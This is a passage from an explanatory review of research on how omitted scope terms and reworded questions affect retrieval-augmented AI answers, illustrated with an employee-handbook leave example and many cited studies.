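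In up to 55% of cases, at least one of the two human rewordings reversed the decision on whether to search. Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because the rate on one collection was still 44.6% when the team removed randomness from the model's choice of words.

Many reversals did no harm, because the model could answer correctly either way or ran an unnecessary search. Harmful reversals, in which the model skipped a search it needed, reached 9.4% with spelling errors. They would be more serious for a private document, because a model may have learned a fact from Wikipedia but has not learned an employer's leave figures.

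Spelling errors also lowered accuracy. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the larger of the two main models scored 63.4% on the original questions and 50.6% on the misspelled versions. The misspellings were heavy, with one sample beginning "Who is ght childer ar the directer".

Human rewordings could lower accuracy just as much. With an embedding retriever, the same model's accuracy on this collection was 59.2% for the original questions, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% for the human versions. The volunteers reworded only 100 questions per collection, compared with 500 for the machine-made versions, so the human figure is less certain.

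The volunteers' versions were also much shorter than the others. One volunteer mistyped the title "Harvest: 3,000 Years" when rewording a question about which of two films had the earlier-born director. The tool's first two searches were almost the same as for the original question. By the fourth, it was searching for a "korean movie director", though nothing in the question referred to Korea, and it found none of the evidence it needed. This is an example of query drift, in which a reformulated query moves away from what the user meant. A similar mistake could affect deep research agents' searches.

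None of these figures measures the effect of leaving words out. Jang and colleagues wanted every version to keep the original meaning, and showed the volunteers the correct answer to help them preserve it. The 12.8-point drop with spelling errors therefore reflects a fault in the tool, whereas a drop after a real omission would also reflect the missing information.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

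One experiment partly illustrates the difference between changing a question's wording and changing its meaning. For *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland had a language model paraphrase questions from HotpotQA, first without giving it the correct answers and later with them.

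The RAG tool's answers exactly matched the correct ones for 37.0% of the original questions. The score was almost the same, 36.4%, for paraphrases written with the answer in view, but fell to 27.4% for those written without it, because many of these changed the question's meaning. For instance, one turned a question about someone's nationality into a question about their ethnic background.

Rewording alone therefore lowered the score by 0.6 points, and rewording with some change of meaning lowered it by 9.6. The drifted questions differed from the originals in many ways, and only some of them would have lost a scope term. The tool may also have answered a drifted question correctly and still scored zero, because the team marked its answer against the correct answer to the original question.

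The better paraphrases had a small effect on average, but the passages found for individual questions changed a lot. The team measured the overlap between the top five passages for two paraphrases by dividing the number of shared passages by the number of distinct passages in both lists. The average overlap ranged from 27% to 52% across six question collections. Sharing two of five passages gives an overlap of 25%, and sharing three gives 43%, so paraphrases of the same question typically had only about two or three passages in common.

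These differences also affected the answers. On Natural Questions, the team compared answers to different paraphrases and used a language model to judge whether they agreed. Where the passages overlapped least, 41.5% of pairs of answers agreed, rising to 67.0% when the team gave every paraphrase the same passages. Where the passages overlapped most, agreement rose only from 64.9% to 69.2%. Unstable searches caused much of the disagreement in the low-overlap group, but about a third of the pairs disagreed even with identical passages.

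### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

The same team developed a training method, Con-RAG, to reduce this disagreement. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For each question, the model writes g answers to each of n paraphrases. The reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to all the answers to the other paraphrases:

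r(i, j) = 1 / ((n − 1) × g) × the sum of sim(o(i, j), o(u, m)) over every paraphrase u other than i and every answer m

Here o(i, j) is the answer and sim is a simple measure of shared words. The team used four answers to each of six paraphrases and compared each answer with only a sample of the others to save computing time. For questions with short answers, it added a second reward for matching the correct answer.

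The method worked well on paraphrases. For an 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, agreement between answers rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exact matches with the correct answer rose from 56% to 77%. On Natural Questions, where the team trained for agreement alone, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3% but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The team warns that "consistency is not correctness", since a tool that repeats the same wrong answer may look more trustworthy than one whose answers vary.

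Such training could teach a model to ignore a scope term that matters if one of the supposed paraphrases left that term out. Suppose that five versions of the leave question mention part-time staff and a sixth says only "staff". The model answers "17 days" to the first five. A careful answer to the sixth would be "28 if full-time, 17 if part-time", but only one of its six words appears in "17 days", so its similarity to the other answers is about 0.17. A bare "17 days" would score 1, so the model would be rewarded more for guessing than for covering both groups.

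Showing the paraphrasing model the correct answer is only a partial safeguard, because it can catch a paraphrase that excludes that answer but may miss one that also allows others. The team's instructions require the same answer to fit every paraphrase, which rules out a question about ethnic background when the answer is a nationality. They don't clearly rule out "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?", because 17 is one of the answers the handbook supports. For questions with long answers, the team didn't give the paraphrasing model an answer.

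Some evidence suggests that training did not make the model stop using scope terms altogether. Exact matches on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which includes questions that identify a film by its year, rose from 28% to 39% after training. A model that had stopped using scope terms should have done worse on questions that depend on them. The model also did not seem to fall back on safe, generic answers. After training on Natural Questions, it was as accurate as the untrained model on a different collection, at 74%.

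A few mislabelled paraphrases in the training data could still reward guessing. A direct test would use pairs of queries that differ in one scope term, such as "part-time" and "full-time", plus a version with neither. Given the same documents each time, the model should answer the first two differently and respond to the third with both figures or a question. Comparing the results before and after training would show whether making the model more consistent had also made it less sensitive to scope terms.

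Con-RAG trains only the model that writes the answer and leaves the retriever unchanged. If dropping "part-time" from the question pushes the right passage out of the top 20, the trained model won't receive the 17-day figure either.

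## What the model assumes when the user does not say

Even if the search finds every relevant passage, the answer can be wrong because the model has to work out which case the user meant. If the question says only "staff" and the model receives both leave entitlements, it can report both, ask the user which one applies, or pick one. If it picks one, it makes a default assumption, which means it fills in a detail the user left out, such as "full-time".

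What the model assumes could depend on which passage is most prominent, which case was most common in the training data, the language of the question, or what the user said earlier in the conversation. Researchers have tested some of these factors much more thoroughly than others, and often without giving the model any documents.

### Prominent passages and common cases

The model may be more likely to use the full-time figure if that figure comes first in its input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in multiple-choice and multi-document tasks in five languages. Position made a noticeable difference for small models and for languages other than English, but almost none for models that reason at length before answering. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured how political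 bias in retrieved documents carried over into answers. Mistral relied most on documents near the start and end of the list, while Qwen relied more evenly on documents throughout it. These results show that position can influence an answer, but not that it determines how a model reads "staff".

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that models favour common cases. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, they gave models questions with several valid readings and examined the failures. In one type of failure, which they call the "default entity trap", the model chose the globally dominant reading, such as the US over the UK or a film over a radio programme, when the simulated user meant the other. They don't report how often this happened, and they didn't trace it to the training data.

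*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives numbers, but only for multiple-choice questions. In its hardest test, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. Correctness had a strong negative correlation with the popularity of the chosen option in every model family, with averages from −0.76 to −0.95. The design probably accounts for part of this, since the right option was always the least popular. Each question had only one right answer, so the models were making factual mistakes rather than choosing between readings of the question.

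The search can also favour familiar answers. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) argues that an embedding retriever may rank passages containing an answer it learned in training above passages with other valid answers. A retriever is unlikely to have learned one employer's leave figures, but it could still rank a passage higher because it contains a figure that is common elsewhere.

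### The language of the question

Language is the best-tested influence on what the model assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Paid leave and family leave policies", without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese to four models from US developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

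They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One condition had no system prompt, another used one requesting a direct and concise answer from a helpful assistant, and the third required a single best answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. A second person relabelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

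The table combines the paper's figures for the two groups of models. The last column covers responses that compared several countries or stayed general.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | No single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful assistant | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
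| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

The models used US rules for most English prompts only when the instructions required a single answer. Otherwise, more than 70% of the English responses didn't settle on one country. The models used Chinese rules for about half of the Chinese prompts under all three conditions.

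Language had the same effect in all seven models, so the developer's country cannot explain the pattern. Across the three conditions, models from US developers used US rules in 42.9% of responses to English prompts but only 0.7% of responses to Chinese ones. A Chinese speaker working in Germany could therefore get advice based on the wrong country's law, wherever the model was developed.

Wang and Suresh suggest that English web text mentions US institutions especially often, and that human feedback during training may reinforce the pattern. Their audit can't separate these causes from small differences in translation or from hidden instructions that providers add. The prompts were also isolated noun phrases, without the context people add in a real conversation, so the audit doesn't show whether an earlier mention of Germany would outweigh the language of the question.

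The models had no documents to work from either. If the only file is one company's handbook, the model has no second set of rules to choose based on the question's language. The risk is greater for a multinational firm that stores American and Chinese handbooks together. A question in English might also match the English handbook better in the search, before the model chooses which rules to apply.

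### Scoring answers that silently assume US rules

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of mistake in answers to real English-language queries from chatbot users. Their scoring rule first checks whether the query points to a country, for example by naming a US state or mentioning Britain's NHS. If it doesn't, an answer fails when it treats US agencies, laws or dollar limits as if they applied everywhere. It passes if it clearly says the information is specific to the US, or if its content is the same in every country.

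By this rule, an answer to "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" fails if it lists only American agencies without a caveat. It fails even if it describes American hiring correctly, because nothing in the question suggests the user means the US.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed an average of 9.1% of the time without web search and 13.1% with it. Search lowered Gemini's rate from about 14% to 9% but roughly doubled Claude's, from about 10% to 21%. The team tested only for significant reductions, so the test doesn't show whether the increases were more than chance.

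These rates are lower than the 23.6% in the jurisdiction audit partly because Wang and Suresh chose only topics on which countries' rules differ, while many of the real queries had answers that don't depend on the country. The scoring is also uncertain. Two annotators agreed only modestly on this criterion even after discussion, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

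### What a 41.1% success rate measures

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied defaults in the instructions that developers write for AI applications. The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt included ten of the requirements, and they checked whether the output also met the other ten.

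The original study found that in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. These cases are successes, since the model did what the developer wanted without being told. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, present the figure as a failure rate, writing that models "silently supply assumed values for omitted facts" 41.1% of the time, which the study didn't measure. Their wider concern, that people without lawyers leave out facts that matter, doesn't depend on this figure.

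The models reliably met 70.7% of unstated formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of requirements that applied only in particular conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Most readers want a clear layout, so one default suits nearly everyone. A rule that applies only to part-time staff is more like the weather warning, because the model has to identify a special case that might matter.

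Defaults were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as results for stated ones.

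The study didn't test questions about documents, but the same thing could happen with them. A tool that reads "staff" as "part-time staff" this month might read it as "full-time staff" after an update, even though the handbook and the question are the same.

Yang and colleagues consider underspecification less serious for ordinary users, who can keep trying until they get one satisfactory response. This makes sense for tone or layout, but less so for facts, because users may not notice a wrong figure.

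### Asking the same question several times

When a question leaves something out, a model might fill it in differently each time. Some tools therefore collect several answers to the same question and treat differences between them as a sign that the question is unclear.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this idea on programming tasks. They used 378 short Python problems in three altered versions: ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to 25 programs per task. The researchers ran the programs on the same test inputs and treated programs as indistinguishable if their outputs always matched.

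With ten samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the altered tasks produced only indistinguishable programs, depending on the model and type of alteration. With 25 samples, the share was between 23.8% and 61.6%. The incomplete tasks, which leave out one or more requirements, are most like a query with a missing word. With ten samples, their rates were 66.1% for Claude, 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and 50.3% for Qwen.

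Agreement is harmless if the model has guessed correctly, but GPT-4.1-mini often guessed wrong. On 32.3% of the incomplete tasks, its programs all behaved alike and were all wrong. These made up more than half of the tasks on which its programs agreed. One of the original problems, for example, asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude repeatedly returned the largest number, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

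Ten samples can miss an omission. If a model reads "staff" as full-time 95% of the time and as part-time 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that ten answers all assume full-time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 25 answers, it is still 28%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that ruling out any alternative reading with a probability of 1% or more, at 95% confidence, takes about 300 samples. Running each of the 378 original problems through Claude that many times would cost over $391, compared with about $1.30 for one sample each.

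Similar results appear for factual questions, although written answers are harder to compare than programs. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, removed key context from 539 questions, and human annotators checked that nobody could answer the new versions without clarification. The team tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and 16 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. The models overwhelmingly chose one reading and almost never asked for clarification. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on complete questions they got wrong.

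All 16 methods became less useful when the team mixed the unanswerable questions with complete ones. The score for one method based on agreement between sampled answers fell from 0.555 to 0.372, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is ideal. The study didn't include models that reason at length, and it didn't give the models any documents.

Documents could change the result in either direction. A model that sees both leave figures may vary its answer or report both. But if the search found only the full-time passage and each new sample uses the same passages, every answer is likely to be 28, because repeating only the writing stage can't reveal a case that the search missed. Su and Cardie also found that retrieved context made models even less likely to ask a clarifying question.

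Rewording the question before each attempt doesn't necessarily help. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model has to interpret an ambiguous question to reword it, so the new versions tend to share one reading. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues note that answers can vary because the model doesn't know the facts. A tool can check the question when answers conflict, but it shouldn't take agreement as evidence that nothing is missing.

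### When a guess is safe

People routinely leave out what they expect a listener to infer, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. A tool that asked about every omission would be tiresome. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity in general-knowledge questions, the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. Wen and colleagues suggest that some omissions may be mild enough for a research agent to infer a plausible reading.

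Test scores can make defaults look worse than they are. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 completed only 31.8% of Dutta and colleagues' general-knowledge conversations without a wrong assumption or an unnecessary question, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.5%. The researchers took 1,142 questions with a total of 3,649 readings and treated each reading in turn as the one the user meant. A model that always gave the correct answer for one fixed reading of each question would therefore score 1,142 out of 3,649, or 31.3%. Real users don't divide evenly between readings, so a sensible default should suit more than 31.3% of them.

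In the handbook example, it is usually safe to assume the user means the current year. That assumption is wrong for someone who left in December 2025 and is checking their final pay, because they need the 2025 figure.

It is riskier to assume that the user works full-time, even if most staff do. Suppose 80% of staff are full-time and everyone is equally likely to ask. A tool that always answers "28 days" will be right 80% of the time but wrong for every part-time employee, who could book 11 days they don't have. Giving both figures avoids this and takes only a few more words.

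## How often answers go wrong when a key term is removed

The leave example shows that a missing word can produce a wrong answer, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires an experiment, and many published experiments do not meet every requirement of a fair test.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same documents and the same question, with and without the key term. Comparing a set of vague questions with a different set of precise ones is less informative, because the vague ones may be harder for other reasons.

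It can be difficult to write pairs of questions that differ only in a missing term. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary conditions from exam-style finance questions and reported consistent drops in performance. Yet three of the five reasoning models scored higher on the altered English questions than on the originals. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, rose from 69.67% to 86.65%. The two sets don't match exactly, with 604 originals and 457 altered versions, and some alterations changed the question itself. In one example, the original asks which statement about a bond's return is correct, while the altered version asks how far the bond's yield will fall, so comparing scores on the two reveals little about the effect of removing the condition.

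The test also needs a stated rule for what counts as a wrong answer. If the query says only "staff" and the marker accepts only "17", a tool that gives both figures or asks which group the employee means would be marked wrong, even though neither reply would mislead the employee. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and requests for clarification separately avoids this problem.

Testers should also ask each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a tool answers the leave question correctly 80% of the time, with or without "part-time". If a tester asks each version once, there is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance that only the full question gets the right answer, which would make the omission seem harmful even though it had no effect.

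Detecting a real effect on a single question can take many runs. If dropping "part-time" cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, 20 runs of each version would give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point difference. With 100 runs of each, the margin would be about 12 points.

### How much answers vary when the wording stays the same

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard legal questions from real cases, asking which side should win. Each model sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, a setting that should make it always choose its most probable next word.

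In a larger experiment, the researcher ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to keep the output as consistent as possible, and summarised the work in *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025). The table gives the range of consistency across the four models.

| Legal task | Simpler version | More complex version |
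|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | Below 26% |

The researcher ignored differences in wording but required both the reasoning and the conclusion to match. Comparing conclusions alone would presumably have produced higher figures. Reading a leave entitlement from a handbook is probably more like a knowledge question than legal research, so the answers should vary less. But a tester can't assume that, especially if the search may return different passages each time.

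### Questions about company filings and investment funds

The experiments closest to asking AI tools about documents come from finance. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) has 173 questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese, about the official filings of 61 companies. Each question has at least two correct answers, depending on a detail it leaves out. The answer to "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could be $46.75 billion for the whole company in 2023 or $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment.

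For each question, the team chose an intended reading and a default reading that a non-expert would assume. The models could search for the relevant filing passage, and in one condition they also received the missing detail. The table shows how often their answers matched each reading.

| Model | Intended reading, detail missing | Default reading, detail missing | Intended reading, detail supplied |
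|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 37.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 10.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3% | Not reported | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8% | Not reported | 91.9% |

The models could find the right number when the question specified which one the user wanted. When that detail was removed, GPT-4o gave the intended answer to 21 of the 173 questions, the default answer to 64 and neither to the other 88. A response that matches neither answer isn't always a factual mistake, since it may follow a third valid reading of the question. GPT-5-mini also scored zero on both readings because it requested clarification instead of answering.

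These figures greatly overstate how often an ordinary omission would cause trouble, because the team deliberately chose questions whose intended reading was hard to guess. It tried each question ten times without the missing detail and discarded the question if two or more attempts found the intended answer, which removed cases where a sensible assumption would have worked.

The team counted four plausible readings for the typical question, so choosing one at random would match the intended reading about 25% of the time. Five annotators who saw the question and the passage, but not the missing detail, also did poorly, choosing the default reading 66% of the time and the intended one 34%. They rarely reported noticing that a second answer was defensible.

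The team's choice of default is sometimes odd. In the Meta example, the default is the Family of Apps figure, although someone asking for a company's operating income would more naturally want the company total. A tool that gave the total would get credit for finding the intended reading when it had only made the obvious assumption.

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, used a less selective set of questions about Indian mutual funds. Each fund has a Direct plan and a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year in its Direct plan and 13.97% in its Regular plan. A question about the fund's return is therefore incomplete unless it names the plan.

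The team gave eleven current models real price records for ten funds. Some questions named the plan and others omitted it. Another group either stated or omitted whether the investor paid in a single sum or monthly instalments. When the questions included these details, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of them correctly, and most of the other models answered 75% to 99% correctly.

When a detail was missing, 149 of 713 answers, or 21%, gave a figure without naming the missing detail or asking about it. Five models produced 140 of these answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. In 81 of those 149 answers, the model assumed a single payment, although the investor had written about investing "since 2021" and the records showed no payments that could confirm or contradict the assumption.

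The 21% isn't an error rate, because a silent assumption can be right. It also excludes answers that gave no figure and answers that the two AI models reading the results interpreted differently. But the records labelled both plans clearly, which made the choice between them easy to detect for the models answering the questions. A search that returned only one plan would have hidden that choice.

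Another of the team's experiments shows that a more precise question doesn't help if the source is unclear. Three older models answered 14 questions in three wordings each, giving 126 answers. They gave 7 wrong answers when the records were clearly labelled, and 96 when the only record had a vague label and lacked the requested figure. Rewriting the questions to name the required data field reduced wrong answers only from 131 to 130 out of 558 pairs. Similarly, if a handbook passage contains a leave figure but not the year, adding "in 2026" to the query may not help the model determine whether the figure is current.

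Repeated runs can also show whether a failure is accidental. When the team removed an investor's country of residence from the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated the payout for a resident of India in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the country was missing. The true rate of mentioning it could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of never mentioning it in 20 runs. The team chose this model because it had failed in earlier trials, so although the failure was consistent here, it may not be common.

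### Removing the subject of a general-knowledge question

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tests omission directly, though without documents. It pairs each of 142 factual questions with a shorter version that has the same correct answer but leaves out the main referent, the person or thing the question is about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

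The study used 78 general questions and 64 specialist ones. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers, then asked five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to answer every question in both forms. Each form received 710 replies (142 questions × 5 models).

| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) | −199 |
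| Wrong answer | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) | −28 |
| No answer, usually a request for clarification | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) | +227 |

When the key term was removed, the models gave 28 fewer wrong answers but also 199 fewer correct ones. The last row grew by 227 replies, mostly because the models asked what the question referred to.

The number of wrong answers fell from 273 to 245, but the error rate rose because the team calculated it only from attempted answers. It was 273 / (425 + 273) = 39.1% for the full questions and 245 / (226 + 245) = 52.0% for the shortened ones. A user who leaves out the referent is slightly less likely to receive a wrong answer, but any answer the model does give is more likely to be wrong.

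The models differed much more in how their error rates changed than in how often they asked for clarification.

| Model | Asked or declined, referent removed | Error rate, full question | Error rate, referent removed | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
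| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

Nemotron's error rate rose by less than 3 percentage points and Gemma 3's by more than 18. Each model gave at most 142 answers in each condition, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

### Could chance explain the increase?

Sadi and colleagues asked each version only once per model, at temperature 0. They had planned to repeat some questions to measure consistency but did not. Their paired design still helps separate the effect of the omission from random variation, because chance should turn correct answers into wrong ones about as often as it turns wrong answers into correct ones.

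In 469 cases, the same model attempted both the full and the shortened version of a question. It answered only the full version correctly in 97 cases and only the shortened version correctly in 20. In the remaining 352, it got both versions right or both wrong, so those cases provide no evidence about whether shortening a question helps or hurts accuracy.

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement. If the omission had no effect, the 117 disagreements should split roughly evenly, with about 58 or 59 in each direction. The test statistic, with a small correction for using whole numbers, is:

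(|97 − 20| − 1)² / (97 + 20) = 76² / 117 ≈ 49.4

Without a real effect, a value this large would occur about twice in a trillion experiments. That probability is somewhat too low, because the test treats the pairs as independent even though five AI models answered the same 142 questions. The team therefore also used a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between AI models. This statistical model estimated that the omission multiplied the odds of an error by 4.12 (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 6.14).

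The odds of an error are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer. They rose by a factor of 4.12 for a given model answering a given question, but by a factor of only 1.69 across all attempted answers, so the result doesn't mean that errors became four times as common.

The rise in the overall error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, or 12.9 points, understates the harm to questions that the models answered both times. Among those 469 pairs, a net 77 (16.4%) became wrong. The two figures differ because the models tended to ask for clarification on questions they found harder. Their answers to the full version were wrong about 46% of the time when they asked for clarification of the short version, compared with about 36% when they attempted both versions.

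The paper's largest difference in error rates, 38.2 points, is between complete general questions (28.9%) and shortened specialist ones (67.2%). This comparison is less useful for measuring the effect of omission because the questions differ in difficulty as well as completeness. Specialist questions had a higher error rate overall, at 57.4% compared with 34.0% for general ones.

### How rarely the models signalled a guess

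Across full and shortened questions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", to warn users that the model might be guessing. Wrong answers to shortened questions included a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. But the models hedged so seldom that their wording was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. It scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

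Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to shortened questions (5.7%) stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. Counting these answers is more useful than counting hedged ones, because a part-time employee who reads "28, assuming you work full-time" can see that the figure may not apply to them, whereas "I think the answer is 28" gives them nothing specific to check.

### Why the scoring rule mattered

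The first round of scoring counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers and a few as correct. After checking replies that contained clarification or refusal language, the team relabelled 247 of them as non-answers. Of these, 238 were replies to shortened questions.

Counting all 238 of these responses as wrong would have raised the error rate for shortened questions from 52% to about 68%, or (245 + 238) / (471 + 238). The rate for full questions would have been only about 40%, so treating sensible responses as errors would have increased the apparent effect of the omission from 13 points to 28.

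Although the two human raters agreed closely, both made this mistake, labelling all 19 such replies in their shared sample as wrong. Agreement between raters shows that they applied the same rule, but not whether the rule was right.

Fourteen of the questions were also faulty because they referred to multiple-choice options that the models could not see, so even the "full" versions were incomplete. Excluding these questions lowered the error rates to 34.1% for full questions and 48.8% for shortened ones, but slightly widened the gap between them.

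The question "Of which tribe was this chief?" is missing more than "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?", which lacks only the word "part-time". The first doesn't identify the chief, while the second still leads a tool to the right handbook and a choice between two figures. A reasonable answer to the second question should therefore be easier to give, but the tool may also be less likely to detect that anything is missing. The experiment averages over omissions of different severity, so it can't separate these effects.

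### How many test questions are incomplete already

Researchers can also look for incomplete questions in existing collections and test whether models do worse on them. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify 3,824 questions from four widely used collections. It labelled 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA as underspecified and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions require several steps. The shares for Natural Questions and HotpotQA fell between these.

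These percentages depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Its labels were correct for 71% of 855 questions that earlier researchers had annotated and for 77% of 150 others that an expert had checked. If it were 77% accurate on both complete and incomplete questions, it would label 23% of a collection of complete questions as underspecified. TriviaQA's 15.9% is below that level, so the classifier must mislabel complete questions less often there, but the figure doesn't show how many TriviaQA questions are really incomplete.

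The result for FRAMES is less sensitive to this problem. If the classifier is 77% accurate on both types of question, an observed rate of 53.4% would correspond to a true rate of about 56%. However, some of the labels are debatable. One flagged question asks about a vaccine for the disease that killed a composer's father. It identifies the composer clearly, but the classifier flagged it because historians dispute the cause of death, which adding a missing word wouldn't settle.

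*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) found similarly high rates in two collections of questions about pictures, 59% for E-VQA and 47% for InfoSeek. Information about place was missing most often in both, from 27.5% and 30.3% of questions respectively. Time limits were missing from 10% and 2%. Some of these questions would not count as ambiguous under the stricter rule that Lee and colleagues propose because, for example, an animal can live in both North America and the United States.

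Neither set of percentages measures how often users leave something out. Many of the picture questions came from templates that dropped qualifying details, and people who write test questions don't actually need the answers, so a missing word doesn't cause them problems. The results are more useful as a warning about benchmark scores, since a model may lose marks for a valid reading that the question writer didn't intend.

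### What happens when researchers restore the missing detail

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle next had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the underspecified questions to make them complete. Each model answered the other's rewrites, so that neither would benefit from its own phrasing. The table shows F1, which measures how closely the words in an answer match the expected answer, from 0 to 100%.

| Collection | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
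|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, by 7.8 to 20.3 points. The exception was Gemini's score on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions usually contain enough information already.

These gains are an upper bound on what rewriting could achieve, because the rewriting model had the correct answer. For example, one original question was "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The expected answer was Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. A rewriter that has the expected answer can infer which competition the question writer meant, but a tool that receives only the question might confidently add the wrong one.

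Seeing the answer could also lead the rewriter to include extra hints. The researchers checked for this by measuring the word overlap between questions and answers, which stayed below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewriter therefore probably didn't copy answers into the questions, but it could still have added a helpful date or description that used different words.

The rewriting was also incomplete, since the same classifier still labelled 14% to 36% of the rewritten questions as underspecified, depending on the collection and the rewriting model. Given the classifier's error rate, some of those labels were probably wrong too.

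### A link between vague questions and wrong answers

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the largest study in this area, analysed 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering collections. It used 22 linguistic features, such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity, and a language model identified most of them. The study didn't add words to the queries or remove any.

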